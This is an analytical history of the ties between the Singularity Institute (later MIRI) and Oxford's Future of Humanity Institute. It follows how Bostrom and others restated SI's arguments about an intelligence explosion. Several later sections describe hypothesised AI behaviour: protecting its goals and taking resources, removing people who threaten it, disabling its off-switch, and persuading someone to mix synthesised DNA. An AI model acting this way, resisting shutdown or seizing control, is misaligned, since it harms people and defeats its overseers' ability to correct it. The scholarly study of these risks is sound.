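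The result was a 59-page article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) set out the argument for an intelligence explosion as a series of premises that opponents could attack one by one. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of that, and AI++ within decades more, unless something such as a war or a decision to stop prevents it.

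The last step depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis: a more intelligent designer can build a proportionately more intelligent machine. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one that designed it, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total gain never gets much above 21 per cent, and there is no explosion. Chalmers thought such diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he found the proportionality thesis plausible.

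He also accepted much of the rest of SI's case. He wrote that if a powerful machine valued scientific progress and was indifferent to human existence, we could not expect humans to survive in the long run. He leaned towards David Hume's view that a rational agent can have any values, which is close to the orthogonality thesis. On how to give machines the right values, he sent readers to SI's *Creating Friendly AI* for a "far more extensive treatment" than his own. But he thought it optimistic to expect the first such machines to come from designing a provably friendly AI, which was SI's preferred solution. A leading philosopher had thus endorsed most of SI's account of the problem in an academic journal.

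Chalmers's references also show a weakness in Sotala's count. Chalmers cites five works by Yudkowsky or SI, and four of them date from before 2008, so a search limited to SI's papers from 2008 to 2010 would have missed them. The fifth and most recent is Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom, who was at Oxford, co-edited. SI therefore had a little more influence on academic work than its single citation suggests.

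Oxford had other connections with Chalmers's article. His main argument for human-level AI is that people will eventually be able to emulate a brain, and he took his definition of emulation from FHI's roadmap. FHI also helped to organise his lecture at Oxford on 10 May 2010, but he had already put the paper online by 8 April, when a blogger linked to it. In his acknowledgements he thanks Shulman and Michael Vassar, both of SI, for comments on the paper, and none of the other people he names there worked at FHI. SI's Summit got him started, although Oxford gave him useful research and a platform.

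The other Summits are weaker evidence of academic standing. SI aimed them at the general public, and they had some connection to Oxford, since Bostrom spoke at the first one in 2006. People can accept an invitation to speak without thinking well of the host, but Chalmers also wrote the article afterward.

The journal then solicited commentaries, and Chalmers (2012) answered 26 of them in a second article, also called *The Singularity*. The commentators included nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers. By Chalmers's count, about 15 of the pieces endorsed the idea of a singularity or discussed it with some sympathy, three were mildly sceptical and about seven were wholeheartedly sceptical. Bostrom was involved here too, co-writing one commentary with Shulman. The commentaries show that a couple of dozen scholars and writers thought the argument worth a reply, but they aren't a fair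 sample of academic opinion, because people who think a subject absurd are less likely to write about it.

Chalmers's 2010 article provides some of the best evidence that SI's subject had lacked academic standing until then. He wrote that most discussion of the singularity had taken place outside universities, in internet forums, popular books and SI's workshops. He thought academics' resistance to the subject was "a shame" and suspected that its speculative flavour was responsible. The few academic exceptions he listed included Bostrom's 1998 and 2003 papers.

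### A Springer book with three chapters from SI

SI's staff soon published under their own names with an academic publisher. *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, collected 20 chapters on the singularity. Springer released it in April 2013 with a 2012 copyright date. The four editors worked at the universities of Essex, Twente and William Paterson and at Dartmouth College. They invited the contributors and describe the essays as peer-reviewed.

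*The Singularity Hypothesis*, an online table of contents for the book, lists three chapters from SI: one by Muehlhauser and Salamon, one by Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, and one by Yudkowsky on Friendly AI. Critics responded to all three. Nobody on FHI's staff wrote a chapter. The only visible links to Oxford were a response to Muehlhauser and Salamon by Robin Hanson, an FHI research associate, and a citation of Bostrom in the editors' overview as a source for the idea of superintelligent machines.

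More than a decade after SI's founding, its director, Muehlhauser, said that his chapter with Salamon was the first summary of many of SI's main arguments, apart from Chalmers's article, to have the clarity of "mainstream academic form". Academics who had ignored SI's argument before 2010 had seldom had the chance to read it in a form they were used to.

The book's reception is harder to judge. On Springer's page for *Singularity Hypotheses*, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter writes that the singularity has "finally" become an acceptable topic for scientists and philosophers. But publishers print praise to sell books, and Chalmers had counted Hutter among four commentators who were wholehearted believers. Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford, also recommended the book to AI researchers, but he praised its range of views and not SI's in particular.

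### The view from the AI profession

Philosophers could judge whether SI's argument was coherent, but AI researchers were better placed to judge whether it was realistic, and they mostly thought it wasn't. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on the long-term future of the field. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and co-chair Bart Selman, but no one from SI or FHI.

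One of the panel's three subgroups considered whether machines might design ever more intelligent machines and escape human control. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reports "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup suggested that scientists should tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were. But its members wanted more research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that people could study how likely one was.

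The panel therefore gave the idea a little legitimacy while rejecting it as a forecast. Neither institute seems to have had much to do with this. Horvitz and Selman mention the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the novelist Isaac Asimov and futurists in general, but not Yudkowsky, Bostrom or their institutes. Their report shows no sign that Oxford's name was making AI researchers take the danger more seriously in 2009.

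Selman was blunter in later slides for a talk called *Intelligence Explosion*, where he recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck the panel as too alarmist. About five years later, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were at last beginning to see and hear. He did not credit SI or Oxford, though he was explaining a general sense that progress had sped up and may have overlooked other influences. He also recommended "Friendly AI by design", which is SI's term, and put the name of the computer scientist Stuart Russell beside it.

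Russell had come across the term in Yudkowsky's work. Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* quotes a passage from the leading AI textbook, by Russell and Peter Norvig, that sets out Yudkowsky's view that designers should build in friendliness from the start. This was valuable recognition, because AI students around the world learn from that book. Russell and Norvig cite Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited, though they might have found Yudkowsky's ideas anyway.

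### "Had not" and "could not"

There is good evidence that SI had little academic standing before about 2010. Its papers had almost no citations, its staff wanted more prestige, and the leading AI researchers who considered the idea of an intelligence explosion were unconvinced. Chalmers, who sympathised with SI, agreed that academics had mostly avoided the subject.

SI may have been able to win academic standing without Oxford. For most of its first decade it hardly tried, at least by the usual route of submitting papers to journals. Once its staff did try, they had a conference paper within months and three chapters in a Springer book within about two years. They would not have got that far so quickly if academics had refused on principle to hear them.

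Those successes are limited evidence of academic standing, though. Ben Goertzel had organised the 2008 and 2009 conferences on artificial general intelligence while he was SI's director of research, so Yudkowsky's paper went to a fairly friendly audience. The editors of the Springer book had already decided that the singularity deserved a volume. Acceptance by a leading AI journal would have been much stronger evidence, but SI had no such publication. The successes also came after FHI had existed for several years, so some indirect help from Oxford is hard to rule out.

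SI probably needed established scholars to restate its argument before many other academics would look at it. Chalmers did this from Australia, at SI's prompting, so Bostrom was not the only person who could have done it. The phrase "could not have won alone" is too strong if "alone" means "without Oxford".

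## What the ties to Oxford consisted of

The second premise is that SI's ties to FHI attached Oxford's name to SI's ideas. Some of those ties needed much more approval than others. FHI had to satisfy an appointment panel before it could hire a researcher, but Bostrom could presumably let SI name him as an adviser without asking anyone at the university. Outsiders who noticed only the word "Oxford" could not easily tell how much approval a tie had needed.

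### Two chapters in an Oxford book

*Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, probably did more than any other tie to Oxford to put SI's argument in front of academics. Oxford University Press published it in September 2008. Yudkowsky was the sole author of two chapters. One is about biases that may distort people's judgment of global risks. The other, "AI as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", makes SI's case about AI and is the chapter Russell and Norvig cite in their textbook.

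Yudkowsky needed the approval of the two editors and the publisher. Bostrom, one of the editors, was already an ally, so his approval was weaker evidence than a stranger's would have been. Oxford University Press is a department of the university, but it publishes authors from all over the world, and its decision to publish a collection doesn't mean that anyone in Oxford's faculties agrees with a given chapter.

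The imprint was still a useful credential. Cato Unbound's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a short biography in an American think tank's online magazine, names three of his works. It gives no publisher for *Creating Friendly AI*, which came from SI, but it follows the two chapters with "(Oxford, 2008)". This is an ordinary way to cite a book, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that the university had vouched for the contents.

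### The joint papers

People at the two institutes also wrote papers together, at least seven of which came out by the end of 2014. Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* and the *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* list most of the joint papers.

| Year | FHI author | Author from SI's side | Paper | Where it appeared | Who decided to publish it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Sandberg | Shulman | *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* | A European conference on computing and philosophy | The conference's organisers |
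| 2012 | Bostrom | Shulman | *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* | *Journal of Consciousness Studies* | The journal, which had solicited replies to Chalmers |
| 2012 | Armstrong | Kaj Sotala | *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* | *Beyond AI*, a volume from the University of West Bohemia | The volume's five editors |
| 2013 | Armstrong and Bostrom | Shulman | *Racing to the Precipice* | FHI technical report | FHI |
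| 2013 | Bostrom | Muehlhauser | *Why We Need Friendly AI* | *Think*, a philosophy journal for general readers | The journal |
| 2014 | Bostrom | Shulman | *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* | *Global Policy* | The journal |
| 2014 | Bostrom | Yudkowsky | *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* | *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* | The handbook's two editors |

Sotala is a borderline case, since he had written about SI as a donor the year before. But Muehlhauser mentioned in 2012 that SI and FHI were writing a paper together on when advanced AI might arrive, and this was probably that paper.

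Co-authorship is in one respect the strongest tie, because both authors put their names to the same claims. *Why We Need Friendly AI* is the clearest example. Bostrom, an Oxford professor, co-wrote it with SI's executive director, and its title uses SI's own term. He thereby endorsed at least the paper's main claim, which is a much stronger tie than appearing on the same conference programme. The university had no part in this, since academics don't need permission to choose their co-authors.

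These papers went through uneven checking. The one on AI races had no outside publisher at first, and *Link dump future of humanity institute technical reports* lists it among FHI's in-house reports. The journal *AI & Society* received it in April 2015 and published it in May 2016, so for about three years readers had only FHI's word that it was sound. Editors normally commission handbook chapters, which suggests that the editors of the Cambridge volume wanted Bostrom, Yudkowsky or both to write on the ethics of AI. The embryo paper went to a policy journal, but it has nothing to do with SI's argument and shouldn't count towards the premise. None of the other six appeared in a journal where AI researchers publish technical results.

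Shulman's record is the best evidence that an Oxford partner helped SI's staff publish in journals. His timeline lists eight papers from 2009 and 2010, all presented at conferences or published by SI itself. His first two journal articles followed in 2012 and 2014, both with Bostrom as co-author. Bostrom's name may have helped get the articles accepted, but the pattern fits equally well with the later papers being better. The conference paper with Sandberg is about 2,400 words long and the journal article with Bostrom about 11,500, so they are hardly the same kind of work. Bostrom also had long experience of writing for philosophy journals, which would have helped Shulman wherever Bostrom worked.

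Six of the seven joint papers appeared in 2012 or later, when Chalmers's article had already been out for two years. They therefore weren't what first drew scholars to SI's argument.

They did become credentials later. Yudkowsky's biography on MIRI's *Our Team* page, in a copy from December 2024, names one publication, the Cambridge chapter "with Nick Bostrom".

### Who held titles at both institutes

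At least four people had a formal connection with both institutes at some time, though the evidence for some of the dates is poor.

SI named Bostrom as an adviser. *Singularity Institute* (2011), a blog's copy of the charity's April 2011 Wikipedia entry, lists "Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom" first among SI's advisory board members, ahead of Peter Thiel. The copied entry is weak evidence for the appointment, but better evidence that an outsider would have seen Oxford's name in a description of SI. Bostrom's CV mentions that he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association but doesn't mention the SI role. The CV dates from after FHI's closure, so he may have dropped a minor role from years before.

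The role may have involved very little. In a 2012 comment on a post by Karnofsky about SI, Muehlhauser recalled phoning the advisers when he became executive director. Most told him that nobody from SI had ever asked them for advice. He didn't say whether Bostrom was among them, and Bostrom may well have been an exception, since he was already writing with SI's staff. Still, anyone who took the advisory board as a sign that eminent people were supervising SI's work would have been wrong about most of its members.

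Carl Shulman had a research post at SI and a lesser title at FHI. LessWrong Wiki's *Carl Shulman* describes him as a research fellow at MIRI. According to AI Prophecy Index's *Carl Shulman*, he was an FHI research associate from 2012 to 2024, but the profile is unsigned and its dates could be wrong. If they are right, he had already written with Sandberg when FHI gave him the title, so FHI was recognising an existing working relationship.

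A *research associate* at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was an outside researcher with a formal link to the institute, normally unpaid. FHI did not have to fund a salary and presumably did not need an appointment panel's approval. The associate could use Oxford's name in public. The speakers' biographies for FHI's 2008 *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* introduce Robin Hanson as an economist at George Mason University and a research associate at FHI, "University of Oxford". The title did not require him to agree with anyone, and he was one of the most persistent critics of SI's views on the intelligence explosion.

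SI gave out a similar title. *The Singularity Institute is expanding its research program* explains that its research associates were not salaried, though SI might pay for their travel to conferences. A reply below the announcement adds that the scheme let SI support more research "with almost no increase in our funding levels". Both institutes could therefore give out the title at little cost, and an outsider shouldn't have read much into it.

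Daniel Dewey's tie was different because Oxford employed him. He was an SI research associate before FHI hired him in 2012. His later title, according to an author note for a paper by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, was Alexander Tamas Research Fellow on Machine Superintelligence and the Future of AI. Sandberg says that appointment panels in FHI's early years included outside faculty members. If that was still the practice in 2012, people with no stake in SI had to be satisfied with Dewey. His appointment would then be the only tie for which anyone at Oxford outside FHI assessed a person from SI's circle. But they would have been judging a candidate for a research job, and could approve of him without approving of SI's conclusions.

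MIRI's team page lists Stuart Armstrong, who worked at FHI, as a research associate. The page describes him as the co-founder of a company, Aligned AI, and doesn't say when he received the title, so it isn't evidence that he had one at SI before 2014.

### From Overcoming Bias to LessWrong

LessWrong grew out of *Overcoming Bias*, an Oxford-supported group blog about rationality that Robin Hanson started on 20 November 2006. The *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* lists 21 contributors from one of the blog's earliest versions, including Bostrom and Sandberg from FHI, as well as Yudkowsky and Shulman. Sandberg counts the blog as part of FHI's outreach and calls it a seed for LessWrong, which opened in February 2009. *Overcoming Bias* later became Hanson's personal blog.

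FHI then sponsored LessWrong too. The forum post *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes FHI as one of the site's three co-sponsors. It is unclear what the sponsorship amounted to, and FHI's direct contributions were minimal according to the FHI timeline. Sotala found in 2011 that both institutes claimed credit for LessWrong. He gave the credit to SI because the site was largely Yudkowsky's creation and he wasn't sure what FHI had done.

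Sponsorship of a forum is even weaker evidence of quality than a research associate's title, because members wrote the posts and no one at Oxford reviewed them before they appeared. Much of the writing was about rationality, so the sponsorship linked Oxford to SI's community more than to its argument about AI. It could have somewhat reassured readers who wondered whether the site was respectable, but academics who disliked the forum might equally have thought less of FHI.

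FHI also benefited from the arrangement, because it was short of money and SI's forum, LessWrong, was a good place to find potential donors. The post about FHI's funding asked LessWrong's readers for donations, and many of them had come to the forum because of Yudkowsky. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, told the post's author that the research team had grown to seven, its largest ever, but that FHI still could not employ several people it wanted. Armstrong and Sandberg were then drawing on FHI's unassigned money while they waited for grants, and Armstrong stressed that donations of any size were welcome.

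### Whether money changed hands

The lists of grants that Bostrom and Sandberg compiled show no direct payment between SI and FHI. Bostrom's CV includes grants as small as one of £5,500 in 2012, and does not name SI as a funder. The lists are not conclusive, because he leaves most private donors anonymous and some of them may also have supported SI. According to Sandberg, private donors provided 20 per cent of FHI's funding between 2005 and 2016.

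SI's supporters could pay for research at Oxford. In a LessWrong discussion of how much good an extra dollar could do, a commenter estimated that a postdoctoral researcher at FHI would cost about $200,000 for two years, including travel and overheads. The commenter was almost certainly Shulman, because a later reply attributes the estimate to "Carl". He added that a donor could earmark the money for FHI to create a post specifically for machine intelligence work.

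Another reader objected that only Bostrom and Sandberg, and perhaps Hanson, seemed to be doing research on AI risk. The respondent conceded that some of FHI's hires had done essentially nothing relevant to existential risk, and guessed that two or three hires would yield one researcher as useful as Sandberg or his colleague Toby Ord. At that rate, a donor who didn't earmark the money would have spent between $400,000 and $600,000 to get one such researcher for two years. The higher figure is close to everything SI spent in 2010. Oxford's prestige was expensive to buy this way, which may be one reason so many of the ties were unpaid titles and shared authorship.

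### What insiders said Oxford was for

Shulman wrote in the same comment that a reason to fund FHI was its advantage, as part of Oxford, in hiring academics and in "lending prestige to the work". He also said that Bostrom was writing an academic book which "pretty comprehensively summarizes the work of folk around SIAI". In these remarks, Shulman came close to stating the premise that people around SI had developed the ideas, an Oxford professor was writing them up, and Oxford would make them more prestigious.

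Shulman worked for SI, however, and had reason to see the book as a summary of his colleagues' thinking. But Muehlhauser, who credited both institutes with the ideas, wrote in 2012 that the book would cover very little of what researchers at SI and FHI had worked out in conversation. If he was right, much of the collaboration took place in private, where it could improve the ideas but could not publicly associate them with anyone's name.

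Muehlhauser, the SI employee who had written in 2011 about the credibility FHI could add, was SI's director by the time he replied to Karnofsky in 2012. In that reply he repeated the point and conceded that SI lacked FHI's "university credibility". According to Muehlhauser, Bostrom had said the same things a few weeks after the original comment, apparently without having read it. So the heads of both institutes seem to have agreed on what Oxford contributed.

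Muehlhauser had a division of labour in mind. FHI would produce peer-reviewed papers, Oxford University Press books and media appearances, while SI would do the stranger research and recruit people through LessWrong and the Singularity Summit. He wrote that Oxford brought credibility to "existential risk reduction", which covers much more than SI's argument about AI. But SI was one of the few organisations working on existential risk, and he was asking people to fund it, so he almost certainly expected SI to gain some of that credibility.

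These statements are good evidence of what insiders hoped for, but not of how outsiders responded, since Shulman and Muehlhauser were mostly addressing people who already took AI risk seriously.

Someone at FHI replied to Shulman's comment, complaining that the institute had to chase academic grants and do less relevant work to get them. With unrestricted money, the writer said, their preferred research would probably coincide "pretty well" with what someone who shared SI's outlook would want. Sandberg later quoted this passage in his history of FHI to explain why its research had been so scattered. A donor who read the reply would have learned that at least one person at FHI was an ally of SI.

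### Ties between people more than institutes

Armstrong's account from inside FHI suggests a looser connection. Answering questions under the LessWrong post about FHI's funding, he wrote that FHI did interact with SI but tended to deal with "specific individuals" rather than organisations. He named Hanson, Drexler and Ćirković, none of whom was on SI's staff. He included SI among the few organisations that resembled FHI, but added that none of them were really that similar.

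Armstrong was talking to potential donors and had told them that no other organisation could easily do what FHI did, so he had a reason to play down the resemblance to SI. But his remark fits the rest of the evidence. No one has described a budget that the two institutes shared, and their joint work came from a few people who knew one another.

Ties of this kind can still lend a university's name to a paper, because readers see who wrote it and seldom ask about relations between the writers' employers. The premise is true to that extent, and Bostrom did the most to make it true. He co-edited the book, co-wrote five of the seven joint papers and appeared on SI's list of advisers. The book, the papers and the advisory board were therefore not independent signs of Oxford's confidence in SI.

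## What the Oxford researchers kept, changed and rejected

FHI's researchers kept much of SI's argument but changed parts of it, and after 2014 some of them disputed it much more openly. This conflicts with the third premise, that SI's ideas passed through Oxford unrevised.

Some of the argument was originally Bostrom's, so when he revised it at Oxford, he was partly revising his own work. SI's summary of its case, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* by Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), ends with a list of six works to read next. Bostrom wrote three of them, all before FHI opened, and Yudkowsky wrote one.

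### From images to definitions

Sandberg's claim that FHI "formalized" earlier discussions rests mainly on the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses. People were discussing both ideas by 2008, in less precise terms.

Yudkowsky argued largely through images. In a draft of his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that one AI design could differ from another more than a person differs from a petunia. He pictured humanity as a tiny circle on a map of all possible minds, to argue that nobody can work out an AI's goals by asking what a person would want. He used the name "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake" for the mistake of assuming that an AI will do something because it could. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it would also need a goal that led it to do so. He thought people made this mistake both when they opposed building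 AI because it could wipe us out and when they supported building it because it could cure diseases.

Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, tried to fill in that step. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) he argued that advanced AI systems would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources, whatever their ultimate purpose. He was not on the staff of either institute, but he had spoken at SI's 2007 Summit. In March 2008 he presented the paper in Memphis at the first of Goertzel's conferences on artificial general intelligence, and he later posted a transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

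Bostrom turned this material into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He kept one of the images, quoting at length Yudkowsky's passage about pulp magazine covers on which insect-like aliens carry off women, as if a giant insect would find them attractive. He credited Omohundro with "two pioneering papers" and said the underlying idea was the same.

| | Yudkowsky | Omohundro | Bostrom |
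|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and intelligence | Possible minds differ enormously, so human motives are no guide | A system with a harmless goal can still do harm | Almost any degree of intelligence "could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal" |
| Which machines the claim covers | Warns against generalising about all possible minds | "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design" | "many intelligent agents" |
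| Strength of the claim | An AI's behaviour depends on its target, which designers must choose | The tendencies will be present "unless explicitly counteracted" | Agents are "likely" to pursue certain means, for a wide range of goals and situations |

Bostrom made the argument more exact mainly by defining intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. This let him avoid a long dispute in moral philosophy over whether there are moral facts that any fully rational being would act on once it understood them. Even if there are, a machine could be a superb planner while lacking whatever faculty grasps such facts. Bostrom borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner.

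Bostrom also qualified the thesis. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He added in a footnote that the thesis is about what is logically possible and doesn't imply that giving a machine a chosen goal would be easy in practice.

At Oxford, Bostrom separated capability from motive more boldly than SI had, making them the two axes of a graph. Yudkowsky had called the division "a useful slice but an anthropomorphic one", and preferred to speak of processes that steer the world towards a target. Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence is also open to an objection. Step 2 of SI's argument depends on a machine that is good at every kind of research, and a sceptic can ask whether something that capable would remain a mere planner that never reconsidered its aims.

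Instrumental convergence came out weaker than Omohundro had left it. Bostrom disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an urge. As he pointed out, most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody has a drive to do it. He then listed four situations in which an agent might deliberately change its own final goal:

- other agents can see its goals, and will only deal with it if it really values keeping promises
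- other agents have preferences about its goals, which it wants to satisfy or frustrate
- it already has a goal about what kind of agent to be
- part of its goal costs more to store than that part is ever likely to be worth

These exceptions qualify Bostrom's 2003 argument that an agent with one top goal would refuse to adopt a different one. He also limited the claim about resources, writing that a superintelligence without rivals would have reason to keep acquiring resources indefinitely, but that rivals would complicate its reasons "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend".

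Another of his examples makes the danger look worse, because even an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips may not stop once it has made them. It can never be completely certain that it has made 32 good ones. If further checking has no downside and the AI has nothing better to do, it will keep checking and gathering resources to check with.

Even with these qualifications, Bostrom's conclusion was close to SI's. A superintelligence that valued only the digits of pi would often have reason to take unlimited resources and remove anything that threatened it, including people. He wrote that such a machine was "probably technically easier" to build than one that valued human welfare. The step from "possible" to "probable" depends largely on that remark, and he gave little argument for it.

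Three anonymous referees commented on the paper, which is more outside checking than most of SI's work had received. But Vincent Müller edited the special issue in which it appeared, and Sandberg counts him as a key member of the FHI team, so the journal was not wholly independent. The paper contains hardly any mathematics. "Formalized" here means that Bostrom stated the ideas precisely enough for a philosopher to criticize them clause by clause. Ough describes this as Bostrom's usual way of working, and writes that he turned "roiling, nebulous concepts into categories".

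### The speed of takeoff in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, covered the whole of SI's argument. His analysis of the speed of an intelligence explosion began with much the same premises as SI's. SI's 2010 paper had described two opposing pressures. Each improvement helps an AI find more improvements, but the easiest ones are found first. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought that several factors favoured a high speed, including a likely glut of cheap hardware by the time anyone wrote the software.

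Bostrom expressed the two pressures as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the amount of skilled effort going into making the system more intelligent, and *recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. Human researchers supply most of the effort until what Bostrom called the crossover, the point after which the system itself supplies most of it.

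The fraction shows that the disagreement about speed is about how recalcitrance changes as intelligence grows. Suppose that after the crossover, effort is proportional to the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel and intelligence grows by the same amount each year. If recalcitrance rises faster than that, growth slows down even though the system is working on itself. The formula can't be used to determine which case is real, because no such machine exists and its recalcitrance hasn't been measured.

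Bostrom defined three speeds for the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He considered a slow takeoff the least likely. Yudkowsky had written in his 2008 chapter that sharp jumps in intelligence were "the dominant probability" and imagined an AI acquiring its own molecular manufacturing in about a week. Bostrom gave more weight to slower transitions than Yudkowsky did, but agreed that people might well have too little time to react.

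Views within SI also differed. In a conversation about MIRI's strategy that Open Philanthropy (2013) published, one speaker, probably Muehlhauser, said that his own probabilities were "more spread out" than Yudkowsky's, which were more concentrated on certain developments. Bostrom's book differs from Yudkowsky's chapter in roughly the same way.

### Outcomes with several powers

Yudkowsky concentrated on what he called the difficult local scenario, in which one project pulls far ahead and its AI has to be Friendly at the first attempt. He thought work on this scenario would still be useful if no sharp jump came. SI's staff continued to give the scenario most of their attention. Muehlhauser and Helm left aside outcomes with several AIs for lack of space in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, their chapter for the Springer book on the singularity.

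Bostrom too thought that a fast takeoff would probably give the leading project enough of an advantage to control the future, and he called a single power in that position a *singleton*. But he also gave a chapter to worlds in which many machines compete, drawing on Hanson's work on the economics of emulated brains. If owners can copy a digital worker as cheaply as a file, the supply of labour grows until wages fall to the cost of running another copy, which may be far below what a human needs to live on. People who own capital could still become very rich.

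This added something new to SI's argument. Bostrom did not think competition between machines would be clearly safer than a singleton, though, and he thought a singleton might emerge later anyway.

### How to choose an AI's values

SI's main proposal was Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition*. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, such an AI would do roughly what existing humans would want it to do if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it could, and understood and controlled themselves better. It would act on these wishes only where most people's wishes would agree. The aim is for programmers to write down a procedure for finding the right values instead of the values themselves. To show why this might matter, SI noted in its 2010 paper that an AI with the explicit moral values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

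Yudkowsky first set out the idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a paper that few journals would have published without changes. He wrote that its contents should stay current until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight. In an update beside this, he wrote that the insight had taken two days.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom credited the proposal to Yudkowsky and treated it as one form of what he called *indirect normativity*. He compared it with two alternatives. In the first, programmers would tell the AI to do whatever is morally right and leave it to discover what that is. This wouldn't depend on what people want, but there may be no moral truth to discover, or morality may require something terrible for us. In the second, they would tell the AI to choose, among the morally permissible actions, one that humanity's extrapolated volition would prefer. This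 would protect people from the most demanding moral theories, but the AI would still have to understand what "permissible" means. Bostrom didn't settle on any of the three.

He therefore compared SI's answer with others instead of simply adopting it, and it did rather well. He agreed with SI that someone had to solve the problem before anyone built the machine.

Stuart Armstrong tried more directly to loosen the requirement to get the goals right at the start. In his 2010 FHI technical report, *Utility Indifference*, he looked for a way to stop an AI from caring about certain events, such as its operators switching it off. If, for example, an AI expects to achieve 100 units of its goal if it stays on and none if someone switches it off, it gains 100 units by disabling the switch. If the designers credit it with 100 units whenever someone uses the switch, it gains nothing by resisting. If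 this worked, it would weaken the claim that designers can't correct their mistakes afterwards. By 2015 Oxford researchers were supplying MIRI with ideas as well as taking them, and that year Armstrong returned to the problem in a paper with Yudkowsky and two other MIRI researchers. They found difficulties with indifference, such as that it gives the AI no reason to keep the switch working, and they left the problem open.

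### How the book credited Yudkowsky

Bostrom openly credited Yudkowsky with coherent extrapolated volition and with the observation that people exaggerate the difference in intelligence between a village idiot and Einstein. On a scale that runs from mice to superintelligence, the two are close together, so a machine could pass from one level to the other very quickly. The book also reproduces Yudkowsky's story of an AI that designs proteins, orders the DNA for them by post and persuades someone to mix the contents of the vials.

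An attentive reader could see that several of the book's most vivid passages came from SI. But its formula for takeoff speed, treatment of competing machines and comparison of ways to choose values were original. MIRI's staff evidently thought they could learn from the book, since in October 2013 they were starting a reading group on the nearly complete draft.

### Hanson's case against a sudden local takeoff

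Robin Hanson disputed step 3 of SI's argument in a long public exchange of posts with Yudkowsky in late 2008, six years before *Superintelligence* appeared. MIRI collected the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI's very rapid improvement of its own capabilities.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which asks for money to develop a set of tools that are good at improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement do occur but usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history have changed the growth rate of the world economy.

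He then offered the real case of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools and led a skilled team that worked on this. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse most of them had seen, along with video conferencing, email and hypertext. If any small group was going to get far ahead of the rest of the world by improving its own tools, this one should have. Instead Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have saved it. He argued that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

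His third argument concerned how far ahead a leader can get. A leader's advantage is larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and smaller when competitors can copy one another, share standards or buy from one another. The first form of life on Earth seems to have eliminated every trace of its rivals. Farming and industry spread much more evenly, which Hanson attributed mainly to leaks of information about them. If AI is more like industry than like the origin of life, no single project's AI will be able to impose its goal on everyone.

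Yudkowsky accepted the factors on Hanson's list and added some of his own. The most important was what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this and the tendency of early wins to produce later ones explained "human brains taking over but Doug Engelbart failing to do so". Engelbart's tools made his team somewhat more productive but didn't change the brains that designed the tools, whereas an AI could redesign the part of itself that does the designing. Yudkowsky also thought the invention of the human brain was a better comparison than farming, which set too low a standard. Hanson answered that he didn't see why AIs should have more of a cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

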